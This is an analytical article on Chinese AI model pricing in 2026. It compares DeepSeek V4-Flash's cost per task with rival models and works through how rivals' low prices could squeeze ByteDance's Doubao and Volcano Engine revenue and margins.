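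The figures for V4-Flash, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 come from the Reuters report. Those for GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max come from The Decoder, and the figure for GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's small model, comes from *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*.

| Model | Developer | Cost per task | Compared with V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | DeepSeek | $0.03 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.05 | about 2 times |
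| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | $0.57 | 19 times |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | $0.86 | 29 times |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | $1.14 | 38 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $1.86 | 62 times |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $3.15 | 105 times |

The multiples are approximate because $0.03 is rounded. If the true cost was between $0.025 and $0.035, Claude Fable 5 cost between 90 and 126 times as much.

The most widely quoted comparison, with Claude Fable 5, is the least useful, because few customers would choose between those two models for the same job. GPT-5.6 Luna is a closer rival. It scored 51 on the index, one point more than V4-Flash, and OpenAI had just cut its price by 80%, to nearly as little as DeepSeek charged. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash matched V4-Flash's score of 50 but was more expensive than both, at $0.50 per task.

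DeepSeek's cost per task had also been low in June, when V4-Pro cost $0.04 per task and scored 44. In July, customers could buy more capability for a few cents.

Among the Chinese models, Kimi K3 scored 57, Qwen3.8-Max 56 and GLM-5.2 51. Zhipu was thus charging 19 times as much per task as DeepSeek for one extra point, while Moonshot's and Alibaba's models scored clearly higher than DeepSeek's. 凤凰网's *中国AI闪电战* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, describes a "DeepSeek death zone" on Artificial Analysis's chart of price and performance, where models are both weaker and more expensive than DeepSeek's. Their developers can either make painful price cuts or spend money on a better model, and the report gives GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max as examples of the second approach.

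### Why Qwen3.8-Max costs more per task than its prices suggest

Qwen3.8-Max's dollar prices were 14 times V4-Flash's for input and 21 times for output, but its cost per task was 38 times as high. Part of the reason is cached input, which agents use heavily and which cost about 89 times as much on Qwen3.8-Max as on DeepSeek's API. DeepSeek discounts cached input by 98%, while most of the industry offers 90%, and Artificial Analysis names DeepSeek's discount as a key reason for V4-Flash's low cost per task.

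The number of steps a model takes also affects the cost of a task. The Decoder reports that Qwen3.8-Max took 64 steps per task on GDPval-AA, up from 14 for Qwen3.7-Max, and used 15 times as many input tokens. Input grows faster than the number of steps because the test resends the whole conversation at each step. If every step adds the same amount of text, going from 14 to 64 steps multiplies the number of steps by 4.6 and the input by about 20.

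As a result, the cost of a task more than doubled, from $0.53 to $1.14, even though Alibaba had cut its dollar prices by 20% or more. Customers may have found the extra work worthwhile. Qwen3.8-Max gained 10 points on the index and reached a rating of 1,739 on GDPval-AA, compared with 1,559 for V4-Flash. Under the usual formula for such ratings, that gap means the AI judges would prefer Alibaba's model in about 74% of direct comparisons.

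### What the average hides

A company's own costs may differ greatly from these averages. Artificial Analysis describes its index as mainly English and text-based, whereas many customers of Chinese models work in Chinese or with images. The V4-Flash figure is also for its maximum reasoning setting, and a customer with simple questions could pay less by choosing a lower one.

The cost per task also depends heavily on the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis has since moved to a new version of its index with different benchmarks. Its *Qwen3.8 Max* page gives a cost of $10.03 per task for the September update of the model, nearly nine times the August figure, even though prices stayed at $2 and $6 per million tokens. Some of that increase may come from the update itself rather than the new tests.

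The cost also depends on who hosts the model. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists 13 providers of V4-Flash. For a mix of 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output, it puts the price at $0.0756 per million tokens, based on the median across providers. The same mix cost $0.058 at DeepSeek's own July prices. Many hosts match DeepSeek's headline prices but not its discount on cached input, so they cost more for agents.

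Perhaps the most important limitation of the cost per task is that it counts every attempt, whether or not the model succeeds. On τ³-Bench Banking, V4-Flash completed 31.1% of tasks and Qwen3.8-Max 51.3%. If each attempt cost as much as the average task in the index, V4-Flash would still be much cheaper, at about $0.10 per completed task compared with $2.22 for Qwen3.8-Max.

That changes if someone has to fix the failures. Qwen3.8-Max costs $1.11 more per attempt in this example, but its failure rate is about 20 percentage points lower, so it is cheaper overall if each failure costs the business more than about $5.50. A few minutes of an employee's time could cost that much in a rich country. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Reuters that many business workflows do not need the very best model. This is most likely to be true of work where mistakes cost little or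 software can catch them, such as sorting messages or writing code that has to pass a test.

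## What did ByteDance stand to lose?

ByteDance probably earned most of its AI revenue from businesses, the customers most likely to compare suppliers' prices. On 30 July, the day before DeepSeek released the new V4-Flash, ByteDance disclosed that its model business had reached $4 billion (about 27 billion yuan) in annualised revenue. That day it also split up Lark, its workplace software unit, to sell more AI to companies.

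### What the $4 billion counts

ByteDance based the figure on average consumption in July, according to 财新网's *字节跳动调整AI业务架构 大模型业务ARR为40亿美元* (2026). Consumption presumably means the value of what customers used that month, rather than the contracts they signed or the cash they paid. It is unclear whether ByteDance included charges to its own apps.

*ByteDance tops China's AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that no Chinese company had publicly claimed a larger AI revenue. ByteDance also said its figure exceeded the combined annualised revenue of China's other model developers, but Caixin (2026) notes that it did not name them.

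A rough check is possible with the rivals' figures in 野生编辑部's *豆包40亿美金ARR，照样得面临终极叙事* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu:

| Company | Annualised revenue (billion yuan) | Date in 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 27.2 | July | Model business, from average consumption |
| Alibaba | More than 8 | May | AI models and applications, including computing power and projects for industry and government |
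| Zhipu | 6.8 | July | API and coding subscriptions, no consumer products |
| DeepSeek | 2.7 to 3.4 | July | About 90% from its API |
| Moonshot | About 2 | June | More than 70% from its API |

The four rivals' figures add up to about 20 billion yuan. Alibaba's is the hardest to compare with the others, because it covers more than access to models and was two months old. If Alibaba was growing at the steady rate needed to reach its target of 30 billion yuan by the end of the year, it would have reached about 12 billion by July, which would raise the rivals' total to about 24 billion. ByteDance's claim therefore looks plausible, but the total leaves out Tencent, Baidu and MiniMax, which together could have closed much of the remaining gap.

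The claim may not have held for long. In November, EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* still put ByteDance at $4 billion, which left $7 billion for the other five companies. That estimate may use broader definitions or an old figure for ByteDance. The article also put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion, so even the largest Chinese seller was small by American standards.

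### Where the money came from

ByteDance has not broken down the $4 billion. 野生编辑部 estimates that about 90% of it comes from businesses, partly because the Doubao app earned little before it had subscriptions. The Chinese business publication LatePost reported that the app took in less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly in commissions from a built-in shop. That is at most 365 million yuan a year, or 1.3% of the total.

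Subscriptions began in late June and would have added to this. Doubao would need about 3.3 million subscribers on the 68 yuan plan, or just under 1% of its monthly users, for subscriptions to supply a tenth of the revenue. It may not have had that many within a few weeks of launch, so the business share could be higher than nine tenths.

The largest single product is probably Seedance, the video generator. 野生编辑部 cites a LatePost report that Seedance was earning more than 1 billion yuan a month at a 70% gross margin, and converts the monthly figure to about $2 billion a year. If the $4 billion includes Seedance, video accounts for about half of it. Neither V4-Flash nor Qwen3.8-Max generates video, so the revenue most exposed to them may have been closer to $2 billion than $4 billion.

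Some of ByteDance's other markets are much smaller. IDC valued China's market for AI systems in car cockpits at 710 million yuan in the first half of 2026 and put Volcano Engine's share at 45%, according to Gasgoo's *ByteDance Adds New Revenue Stream! Volcano Engine Tops AI Cockpit Rankings* (2026). That comes to about 320 million yuan for the half-year, which would be little more than 2% of the annualised total even if all of it counted as model revenue.

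Most of the revenue was also very new. The technology news site 36Kr reported that Volcano Engine's MaaS business took in about 1.5 billion yuan in all of 2025, and that the company had raised its 2026 target from 10 billion to 15 billion yuan. The $4 billion corresponds to about 2.3 billion yuan in July alone. The July figure may cover more products, but many customers had clearly only recently started to spend heavily, so ByteDance had little experience of how they would react to a cheaper rival.

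### Half the market, and 180 trillion tokens a day

In June, Volcano Engine's head, Tan Dai, said the company held 49.5% of China's public-cloud MaaS market, the IDC figure mentioned earlier, and was processing more than 180 trillion tokens a day. According to 龙, in *豆包正式推出收费版，三档定价、最高一年6000元，贵不贵？*, that was about 1,500 times the volume in May 2024, when ByteDance first offered the Doubao models to businesses.

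The market share covers only sales to outside customers. Tan said the 180 trillion tokens also included ByteDance's internal use and the Doubao app, but he did not say how large each part was.

Dividing July's revenue by this volume gives about 0.41 yuan per million tokens, a third of Doubao 2.1 Pro's price even for cached input. Cheaper models and discounts explain some of the difference, but ByteDance probably earned nothing on a large part of the 180 trillion tokens. If half of the revenue comes from video, the average for the remaining tokens is even lower.

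野生编辑部 values a year of these tokens at 33 to 66 billion yuan, based on the lowest prices outside customers pay, and concludes that the pressure from costs far exceeds the revenue. The calculation does not support that conclusion, because it uses selling prices, and serving the same tokens could cost much less.

### What free use costs

Two outside estimates suggest how much ByteDance spends on people who use Doubao without paying. LatePost reported that computing for the app cost tens of millions of yuan a day. In May the brokerage Guolian Minsheng Securities estimated the cost at 132 to 240 million yuan a day, based on the cheapest Doubao model. For comparison, $4 billion a year is about 75 million yuan a day.

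Free use might cost ByteDance between a quarter of its AI revenue and slightly more than all of it, based on LatePost's figure. Based on the brokerage's figure, it would cost about two to three times that revenue, or 48 to 88 billion yuan a year.

The brokerage's estimate may be too high. Spread over 180 trillion tokens a day, it works out to 0.73 to 1.33 yuan per million tokens. That is close to DeepSeek's price for new input on V4-Flash, and DeepSeek reportedly kept most of its revenue as gross profit. It would be surprising if ByteDance's serving cost were as high as DeepSeek's selling price, even if its models are more expensive to run. The two accounts of the estimate also differ on what it covers. 龙 describes it as the daily cost of free service, while 野生编辑部 describes it as ByteDance's overall daily cost, including free service.

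Charging everyone would reduce the cost but could drive users away. Baidu started charging for its chatbot in November 2023 and made it free again in April 2025 under pressure from DeepSeek. ByteDance kept the free version of Doubao when it introduced subscriptions. Doubao still lost about 6.1 million users, or 1.81% of the total, according to one outside estimate that 野生编辑部 treats as unconfirmed. Most of those who left seem to have been light users.

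### Why ByteDance split up Lark

Lark used to be one of ByteDance's six main business units, alongside TikTok, its Chinese counterpart Douyin, Volcano Engine, and units for games and education. On 30 July ByteDance divided it in two. The people who develop Lark joined the Doubao product team under Zhao Qi, who already ran the assistant. Its marketing, sales and customer service staff joined Volcano Engine under Tan, in a new organisation called the Creativity Service Platform. ByteDance continued to sell Lark unchanged.

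TechNode's *ByteDance restructures AI business, merging Doubao and Feishu product teams* (2026) reports that the new organisation sells both model access and software subscriptions. The same sales force therefore now deals with companies that want workplace software and companies that want an API, and can offer both products to either. ByteDance was already testing an enterprise edition of Doubao with some of Lark's customers.

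ByteDance had good reasons to focus on companies. It marketed Doubao to consumers as the exclusive AI partner of China's most-watched television gala during the Lunar New Year holiday in February, when the app reached 145 million daily users. But Lv reports that Doubao and its rivals fell quickly in the app store rankings once their holiday campaigns ended, and that few of the new users became lasting customers. Companies were easier to charge. By ByteDance's own count, nine out of ten new Lark customers in the second quarter of 2026 also bought its AI features.

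Liang Rubo, ByteDance's chief executive, explained the change to staff in August. He said AI was becoming useful for work faster than the company had expected, which made business customers more important. 凤凰网 reports that he listed AI as one of ByteDance's core businesses, along with information platforms and transaction services.

After the reorganisation, Lark's developers worked on making Doubao useful to companies, and Lark's sales staff sold Volcano Engine's models. ByteDance therefore had more to lose if these customers chose a cheaper supplier. It could lose API revenue and also find it harder to sell the office products it was building around Doubao.

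ByteDance also started out weaker in offices than among consumers. The research firm Analysys counted more than 60 million monthly visits to 17 desktop office agents in China. Tencent's WorkBuddy led with 20.97 million, and the Chinese version of ByteDance's TRAE, which began as a coding tool, came second with 12.79 million.

### Doubao Work

On 24 August news broke that the teams behind TRAE and Coze, ByteDance's platform for building agents, would also move to Doubao. The next day ByteDance launched Doubao Work, an agent that can operate the browser and other programs on the user's computer. It can produce documents, spreadsheets, presentations, images, videos and web pages.

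The agent's connection to Lark sets it apart from an ordinary chatbot. An employee who signs in with a Lark account can let the agent use the chats, documents, meeting notes and calendar entries that the employee is allowed to see. The agent saves its work in Lark, where colleagues can edit it and the agent can consult it later. *豆包工作正式发布* (杨, 2026) adds that long jobs can continue on a cloud computer after the user's own machine is off. Companies also get usage quotas, access controls and records of what the agent did.

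This arrangement could make customers less likely to leave. Switching an API to another model can be fairly simple, but a company that leaves Doubao Work loses an agent that can draw on years of its files and conversations. The advantage is smaller for companies that keep their files elsewhere, and Alibaba and Tencent can offer similar connections to their own workplace software.

*实测“豆包工作”* (郝 and 高, 2026) puts the price of Doubao Work at 68 yuan a month, the same as the cheapest Doubao subscription. The product has personal and enterprise editions, and paying users get larger quotas and the newest image and video models. The agent succeeded at all five jobs it was given. In one, it read 116 articles and built a web page from them, and the journalists found no summaries that clearly contradicted the originals. These results are encouraging, but five jobs are too few to show how often the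 agent fails.

Doubao's 200 yuan and 500 yuan subscriptions include four and ten times the quota of the 68 yuan plan. Both therefore charge 50 yuan for the quota that costs 68 yuan on the cheapest plan, a discount of 26%. ByteDance's cost of serving each request does not fall in the same way, so customers who use their full quota are less profitable on the larger plans.

The launch brought in little money at first because anyone who installed or updated the program could claim a free 30-day subscription. Competitors' low prices also limited what ByteDance could charge. Moonshot's cheapest Kimi subscription cost 49 yuan, and in June the basic features of Qwen and Yuanbao were still free.

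At a Lark event on 15 September, Liang repeated his commitment to business customers, saying that ByteDance would devote more resources to the enterprise market, according to Yicai Global's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature*. He gave no budget. He argued that once agents become good enough to use, they have to be closely integrated with the models and with collaboration software.

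### A profitable group with rising AI costs

ByteDance could afford to lose money on AI for some time. Its net profit in the first half of 2026 was $20 billion, down by a single-digit percentage from a year earlier, according to three people with knowledge of the results cited in The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Revenue rose about 30% to $120 billion. TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026) adds that TikTok's advertising and e-commerce outside China contributed much of the growth.

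ByteDance's AI model business took in about $330 million in July, less than 2% of the group's average monthly revenue of $20 billion.

AI probably had a much larger effect on ByteDance's profit than on its revenue. Revenue growth of 30% implies that the company took in about $92 billion in the first half of 2025, when its net profit was $20 to $22 billion. Its net margin therefore fell from about 22–24% to 17% a year later. At the old margin, ByteDance would have earned $6 to $9 billion more in the first half of 2026. At July's rate, the AI business would bring in only $2 billion in six months, before costs. The Information attributes the lower profit to AI spending, though other changes, such as the growth of e-commerce, could also have reduced the margin.

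ByteDance's AI expenses were set to rise further. 野生编辑部 reports that the company had raised its planned 2026 capital spending on AI infrastructure to more than 200 billion yuan, over seven times its annualised AI revenue. If the equipment lasts five years, that spending would add about 40 billion yuan to annual expenses, more than the AI business's annualised revenue. However, some of the equipment may serve ByteDance's other products, and the company was developing its own chips for running models, which could lower its serving costs.

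The reported profits for 2025 are hard to reconcile. According to the same article, net profit fell by more than 70%, yet 200 billion yuan was equal to 60% of the year's profit, which implies a profit of about 330 billion yuan ($49 billion). The two figures probably use different measures of profit.

The first-half results end on 30 June, so they cover the first weeks after the May and June price cuts but not the period after DeepSeek and Alibaba released their new models.

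## How does a rival's low price reach ByteDance's margin?

A rival's price cut lowers ByteDance's margin only if ByteDance or its customers respond. ByteDance might lower its own prices, or customers might leave, bargain harder or choose models on which ByteDance earns less. Its subscribers might also use more computing than their fees cover. By the end of October 2026, ByteDance had not cut the list price of its main language model. Its cloud unit, Volcano Engine, had reportedly earned a gross margin of more than 55% in the first half of the year.

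### What a price cut does to a margin

Suppose a provider charges 10 yuan for a batch of tokens that costs 6 yuan to serve. It keeps 4 yuan, a gross margin of 40%. If it cuts the price by 30%, to 7 yuan, it keeps 1 yuan, and the margin falls to 14%. It would have to sell four times as many tokens to earn the same gross profit.

More generally, if the margin is m and the price falls by a fraction d while the serving cost stays the same,

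new margin = (m − d) ÷ (1 − d)

volume needed to keep the same gross profit = m ÷ (m − d) times the old volume.

The same 30% cut therefore does much more damage to a provider that starts with a thin margin. These figures are illustrative:

| Margin before the cut | Margin after a 30% cut | Volume needed for the same gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −14% | No volume is enough |
| 40% | 14% | 4 times |
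| 55% | 36% | 2.2 times |
| 70% | 57% | 1.75 times |

Lower serving costs can make up for the price cut. If the cost in the first example halves to 3 yuan, the provider again keeps 4 yuan per batch and needs no extra volume. Its margin is then 57%, higher than before the cut.

Profit can fall even if the margin is stable. If price and cost both fall by 30%, from 10 yuan to 7 and from 6 yuan to 4.2, the margin stays at 40% but the provider keeps 2.8 yuan per batch instead of 4. It needs 43% more volume to earn what it did before.

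### What Volcano Engine reportedly earns

The gross margin of more than 55% comes from LatePost's (晚点) *火山引擎重心全面转向商业化，MaaS 上半年毛利率超 55%* (2026) and covers Volcano Engine's MaaS business, which had revenue of 4.8 billion yuan. ByteDance has not published either number, but the revenue is consistent with IDC's figures. IDC valued China's enterprise MaaS market at more than 10 billion yuan in the first half and put Volcano Engine's share at 45.1%, which comes to at least 4.5 billion yuan.

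The average combines very different figures for video and text. Tan Dai said Seedance supplied more than half of Volcano Engine's MaaS revenue in 2026, according to *毛利率或达90%，中国第一台大模型印钞机启动了* (张 and 邓, 2026). *字节豆包日收入不足百万，Seedance毛利率达70%* (高 and 陈, 2026) puts the cost of servers and computing at about 3 yuan for every 10 yuan of Seedance sales.

Together, these reports allow a rough estimate of the margin on everything else Volcano Engine sells, which is mostly access to language models. If Seedance supplied half of the revenue at a 70% margin, the rest must have earned about 40% for the average to be 55%. If Seedance supplied 60% of the revenue, the rest earned about 33%. Both results fall within the 20% to 40% range that UBS estimated for Chinese providers' APIs, so 40% is a reasonable guess for the margin on Doubao's language models.

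Seedance's own margin is uncertain. Several people in the industry told 张 and 邓 they thought it was about 90%, but Tan said the profit was not that high. He also said that the Seedance revenue figures in circulation were too high, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI从业者：字节Seedance2.0毛利率或达90%* (2026). A 90% margin on half of the revenue would imply a margin of only 20% on the rest.

高 and 陈 note that ByteDance mostly buys its own chips and builds its own data centres, so its reported costs also depend on how many years it takes to write off the equipment. Suppose 2 of the 3 yuan in Seedance's costs are for chips written off over five years. Writing them off over three years would raise that expense to 3.3 yuan and cut Seedance's margin from 70% to 57%, without any change in price or use.

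The reported 55% margin also probably excludes the free Doubao app, which is a separate product. A 55% margin on 4.8 billion yuan of revenue gives a gross profit of about 2.6 billion yuan. LatePost estimated that the app's computing cost tens of millions of yuan a day. At 30 million yuan a day, half a year of free use would cost about 5.4 billion yuan, about twice Volcano Engine's gross profit. ByteDance can therefore earn a good margin on the models it sells and still lose money on AI as a whole.

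### What a 20% fall in prices would cost

ByteDance has $4 billion in annualised AI revenue. If its average price fell by 20% while volume and costs stayed the same, it would lose $0.8 billion a year. That is about 2% of the group's annualised net profit, based on the $20 billion it reported for six months.

The effect on the AI business would be much larger. At a 55% margin, $4 billion of revenue yields $2.2 billion of gross profit. Losing $0.8 billion would cut that profit by 36% and lower the margin to 44%. ByteDance would need to sell 57% more at the lower prices to recover the lost profit.

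The loss would be smaller if only language model prices fell. Assuming that language models supply half of the revenue, a 20% fall in their prices would cost $0.4 billion and reduce the overall margin from 55% to 50%. These estimates are rough because they apply Volcano Engine's first-half margin to a revenue figure from July that may cover more products.

### Why ByteDance did not match DeepSeek

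At DeepSeek's July prices, the sample request of just under 50,000 tokens cost about 0.010 yuan on V4-Flash, compared with 0.116 yuan on Doubao 2.1 Pro. To match DeepSeek, ByteDance would have had to cut Doubao 2.1 Pro's price by about 91%. It would then have lost money on every such request unless Doubao's margin was above 91% before the cut.

ByteDance did not publicly cut the price of its main language model in the three months after DeepSeek and Alibaba released their models. On 30 October, 晚点 still listed Doubao 2.1 Pro at its June launch prices, though list prices don't show private discounts.

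Tan had explained the approach to 36Kr in June. He said ByteDance cut prices in 2024 because models could only power chatbots then and were worth no more than that. He argued that by 2026 they could do work central to a customer's business. Cheng's *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices* describes the strategy as relying on stronger models to increase cloud revenue.

ByteDance therefore competed partly by improving its product. It introduced a version of Doubao that it updates two to four times a month, and customers get each update without changing their API connection, according to 张 in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线*. ByteDance must keep training the model to do this, but its gross margin does not include that cost.

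Keeping the price high also makes arithmetic sense. A price cut discounts every customer's price, including for those who would have stayed anyway. With a 40% margin, a 20% cut halves gross profit if volume stays the same. If ByteDance kept its price instead, it would have to lose half its volume to lose as much profit, provided it no longer paid the cost of serving the customers who left.

That calculation is too favourable if the lost customers leave servers idle. A 20% loss of volume would then hurt as much as a 20% price cut. But idle servers seemed unlikely in 2026. *单月营收超10亿元，Seedance 2.0撑起火山引擎MaaS狂奔* (王, 2026) describes users waiting hours for a short video during the Lunar New Year holiday, after which Volcano Engine gave priority to companies with signed contracts.

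DeepSeek soon reduced the pressure by raising its own prices. From 17 August, V4-Flash cost 1.5 yuan per million tokens for new input, 0.05 yuan for cached input and 4.5 yuan for output, and twice as much during Beijing working hours, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). In July, the sample request had cost 11 times as much on Doubao 2.1 Pro as on V4-Flash. At the new prices, it cost about 7 times as much off-peak and 3.4 times as much at peak times, when most business customers are at work. Part of this relief ended in September, when V4.1-Flash brought the off-peak price of new input back to 1 yuan.

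ByteDance did offer discounts on subscriptions for programmers. Volcano Engine cut the monthly price of its 40 yuan and 200 yuan plans to 9.9 and 49.9 yuan for a subscriber's first two months, according to DoNews' *火山引擎推Agent/Coding Plan限时2.5折优惠* (2026), an automatically generated news item. The offer ran from 8 June to 27 August, so it began well before the new V4-Flash was released and ended less than four weeks after. ByteDance could attract programmers this way without lowering its prices for companies that paid by the token.

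### DeepSeek's 2025 cost figures

DeepSeek's own figures from early 2025 suggest that a very low price can still be profitable. ByteDance therefore may not be able to wait for DeepSeek to raise its prices, as it could if DeepSeek were selling below cost.

*DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview*, which DeepSeek published in March 2025, describes one day of serving its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek used an average of about 227 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the day's computing cost $87,072. The servers processed 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion came from the cache, and produced 168 billion output tokens.

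At R1's prices, all those tokens would have brought in $562,027. The profit would have been $474,955, or 545% of the cost, which DeepSeek called a theoretical cost-profit ratio. As a share of revenue, that profit implies a gross margin of 84.5%.

DeepSeek said its actual revenue was much lower because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and API customers paid less at night. Its cost figures used an assumed rent and left out training and salaries. They also excluded servers while DeepSeek was using them for research at night, when demand fell.

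Free use lowers gross margin. If DeepSeek had collected only a quarter of the theoretical revenue, its gross margin would have been 38% instead of 84.5%. At 15.5% of the theoretical revenue, it would have made no gross profit. The same applies to ByteDance, which serves hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing.

Models, chips and prices have all changed since 2025, so the 2025 figures can't be used to work out what V4-Flash or Doubao costs to run in 2026. But they make it risky to assume that DeepSeek's prices are a temporary subsidy. ByteDance may have to reduce its own serving costs to compete over the long run.

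Caching already lowers the cost of agents. 张 gives an average price of 1.96 yuan per million tokens for coding and agent work on Doubao 2.1 Pro, less than a third of the price of new input. If about 1% of the tokens are output, that average implies that roughly 90% of all tokens come from the cache. Caching protects the margin as long as ByteDance's cost for cached tokens falls by at least 80%, the discount it gives on them.

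Scale also helps lower costs, because a provider with many customers can keep its chips busy more of the time by combining their requests and moving work between servers. 晚点 names higher chip use and better scheduling as ways for Volcano Engine to lower its costs further.

### Customers who choose cheaper models

ByteDance loses revenue if customers move their work to a cheaper supplier, even if its own list prices stay the same. Some evidence suggests that customers have become more willing to switch. A person at a leading cloud company told 晚点 that price had become an important factor in customers' choices as some models became similar in capability. Abroad, Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported that customers of American AI companies were switching to cheaper Chinese models.

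Neither report shows that ByteDance was losing customers. In *How ByteDance's Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China's MaaS market*, Cheng reports that ByteDance's market share grew in 2025 even as more competitors entered. In the first half of 2026 it had 45.1% of revenue, compared with Alibaba Cloud's 25.2%. That share is lower than the 49.5% Tan quoted in June, but he was probably quoting a share of tokens rather than revenue, so the difference does not prove a decline. Both figures predate the August releases.

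Customers differ in how much they care about price. Huxiu reported in June that corporate buyers of the most capable models were less price-sensitive. 晚点 cites Moonshot's Kimi as an example of a more expensive model that still sells.

Tan disputes that MaaS customers have no loyalty. He told 36Kr that cloud companies had the same problem when they first rented out servers, and that a model will become harder to replace once a company builds it into its main systems. This is plausible for complicated agents that a company has tested with one model, but less so for simple uses, where a programmer may be able to change suppliers in a few hours. Tan also has an obvious interest in making the business look secure.

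Some customers may save money by switching to a cheaper ByteDance model rather than leaving. Doubao 2.1 Turbo costs half as much as Pro, so if half of the usage moved from Pro to Turbo, the average price would fall by 25% even if list prices stayed the same. The effect on ByteDance's margin depends on how much cheaper Turbo is to run. If its serving cost is also half of Pro's, the margin stays the same, but ByteDance earns half as much gross profit on each token that moves.

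Video gives ByteDance some protection. 张 and 邓 describe video as a better business than text in China because sellers can charge more and face fewer competitors. ByteDance used this pricing power in the spring, when the price of a 15-second Seedance video rose from 0.65 yuan to about 5 yuan in less than a month, according to Huxiu.

Part of the advantage is technical. Generating text token by token requires fast memory and fast connections between chips, whereas a video model like Seedance can process a large batch of data at once. As 高 and 陈 explain, many Chinese-made chips can therefore run Seedance, so ByteDance depends less on scarce Nvidia chips to serve its customers.

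ByteDance also earns money from the videos its customers make. Its short-drama app Hongguo and its video app Douyin promote dramas made with AI, which encourages studios to buy Seedance and brings the apps more advertising. A lower price for Seedance could therefore reduce Volcano Engine's margin but increase revenue elsewhere in the group.

However, video also faces competition. The video company Kuaishou sells a rival model, Kling, whose annualised revenue reached $500 million in early May. 高 and 陈 reported in June that growth had slowed for both Kling and Seedance, and that both needed more customers outside short dramas.

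ByteDance's margin may also fall if language models bring in a larger share of its revenue. Tan told 36Kr that Seedance, the company's video model, was selling somewhat more than the language models, but that he hoped language models would eventually bring in most of the revenue. If margins were, for example, 40% on language and 70% on video, and language grew from half of revenue to 70%, the overall margin would fall from 55% to 49% without any price cuts, though total profit could still rise.

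Growth also gives ByteDance room to absorb some losses. Volcano Engine originally aimed for 15 billion yuan in MaaS revenue in 2026 and raised that target around the middle of the year. After 4.8 billion yuan in the first half, it needed another 10.2 billion to reach the original target. Six months at July's rate would bring in about 13.6 billion. If the two figures cover the same products, Volcano Engine could average 25% less monthly revenue than in July and still reach the original target.

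### Selling DeepSeek's models on Volcano Engine

Other clouds cannot sell Doubao for less than ByteDance does, because its weights are closed, but they can offer ByteDance's customers a cheap open-weight model instead. Volcano Engine has responded by selling such models too, including those of DeepSeek and Zhipu.

Volcano Engine earns a positive gross margin on every type of model service it sells, including DeepSeek's models, according to 晚点. It also benefits when a rival improves, as when Zhipu's progress in coding brought Volcano Engine more revenue. A customer who switches from Doubao to another company's model may therefore remain a Volcano Engine customer.

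ByteDance still earns less from that customer. If it has a 40% margin on Doubao 2.1 Pro, it keeps about 0.046 yuan of the 0.116 yuan it charges for the sample request. If the customer switches to V4-Flash on Volcano Engine and pays DeepSeek's off-peak price from August, the request brings in only 0.017 yuan. Even if ByteDance's margin doubled to 80%, it would keep 0.014 yuan, about 70% less than before.

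Competition is also more direct for these models because Volcano Engine, Tencent Cloud, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek can all sell the same one, so a customer has little reason to pay one of them much more than the others. Hosts may cut prices steeply, as Tencent Cloud did in June when it reduced prices for DeepSeek's V4 models by up to 97.5%. Volcano Engine can stay ahead through speed, reliability and the convenience of one account for many models, but these probably justify only a small premium.

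Hosting protects ByteDance less if the developer charges a licence fee, which could take part of the profit. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 allow it to claim up to 30% of the revenue of large hosts, although 吕 notes that Moonshot negotiates the share case by case. In the earlier example with a price of 10 yuan and a cost of 6 yuan, a 30% fee would leave the host with 1 yuan instead of 4, and a 15% price cut would then cause a loss.

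### Buyers who bargain

Large customers can use a rival's lower price without switching, by showing ByteDance the cheaper offer and asking for a discount. Contract prices are private, so there is no public evidence of how often this happens.

Many customers use Doubao enough to have good reason to compare offers. By June, more than 200 companies had each used over a trillion tokens, double the number of companies at the end of 2025, according to 36Kr. A trillion tokens on Doubao 2.1 Pro cost about 2 million yuan (roughly $290,000) at the average price for coding and agent work of 1.96 yuan per million tokens.

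A discount lowers ByteDance's margin on sales to the customer who gets it as much as a public price cut of the same size would. If customers who account for half of its language-model revenue got 20% discounts, the average price would fall by 10% and a 40% margin would drop to 33%, while list prices stayed the same. The unchanged list price of Doubao 2.1 Pro is therefore only weak evidence that ByteDance's margin has held up.

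Volcano Engine's new priorities may make it less willing to offer discounts. At the start of 2026 it still aimed to increase customers' token use, according to 晚点. From the middle of the year, its main goal was revenue. A discount that doubles a customer's token use without raising its total bill helps a sales team meet a token target but not a revenue target.

A revenue target does not fully protect the margin, because sales staff could still meet it by selling large amounts of a hosted model at a thin margin or by accepting a low price to win a new customer.

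### Fixed fees and heavy users

Heavy users are the main risk to the margin on subscriptions and office plans. Suppose a provider charges a customer 10 yuan a month and expects to spend 6 yuan of that on computing. If the customer uses two thirds more than planned, the provider breaks even. If use doubles, it loses 2 yuan.

ByteDance cannot easily raise its fees to compensate, because Doubao's cheapest subscription, at 68 yuan a month, already costs more than Kimi's. Chinese users are willing to pay an average of 48.3 yuan a month for AI, according to Huxiu.

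At API prices, 68 yuan buys about 585 of the sample requests on Doubao 2.1 Pro. If serving them costs ByteDance 60% of the price, a subscriber becomes unprofitable after about 975 requests a month. Someone who asks a few questions a day would stay well below that number, but an agent that takes 64 steps to finish a job, as Qwen3.8-Max did on average in one test of office work, would reach it after about 15 jobs.

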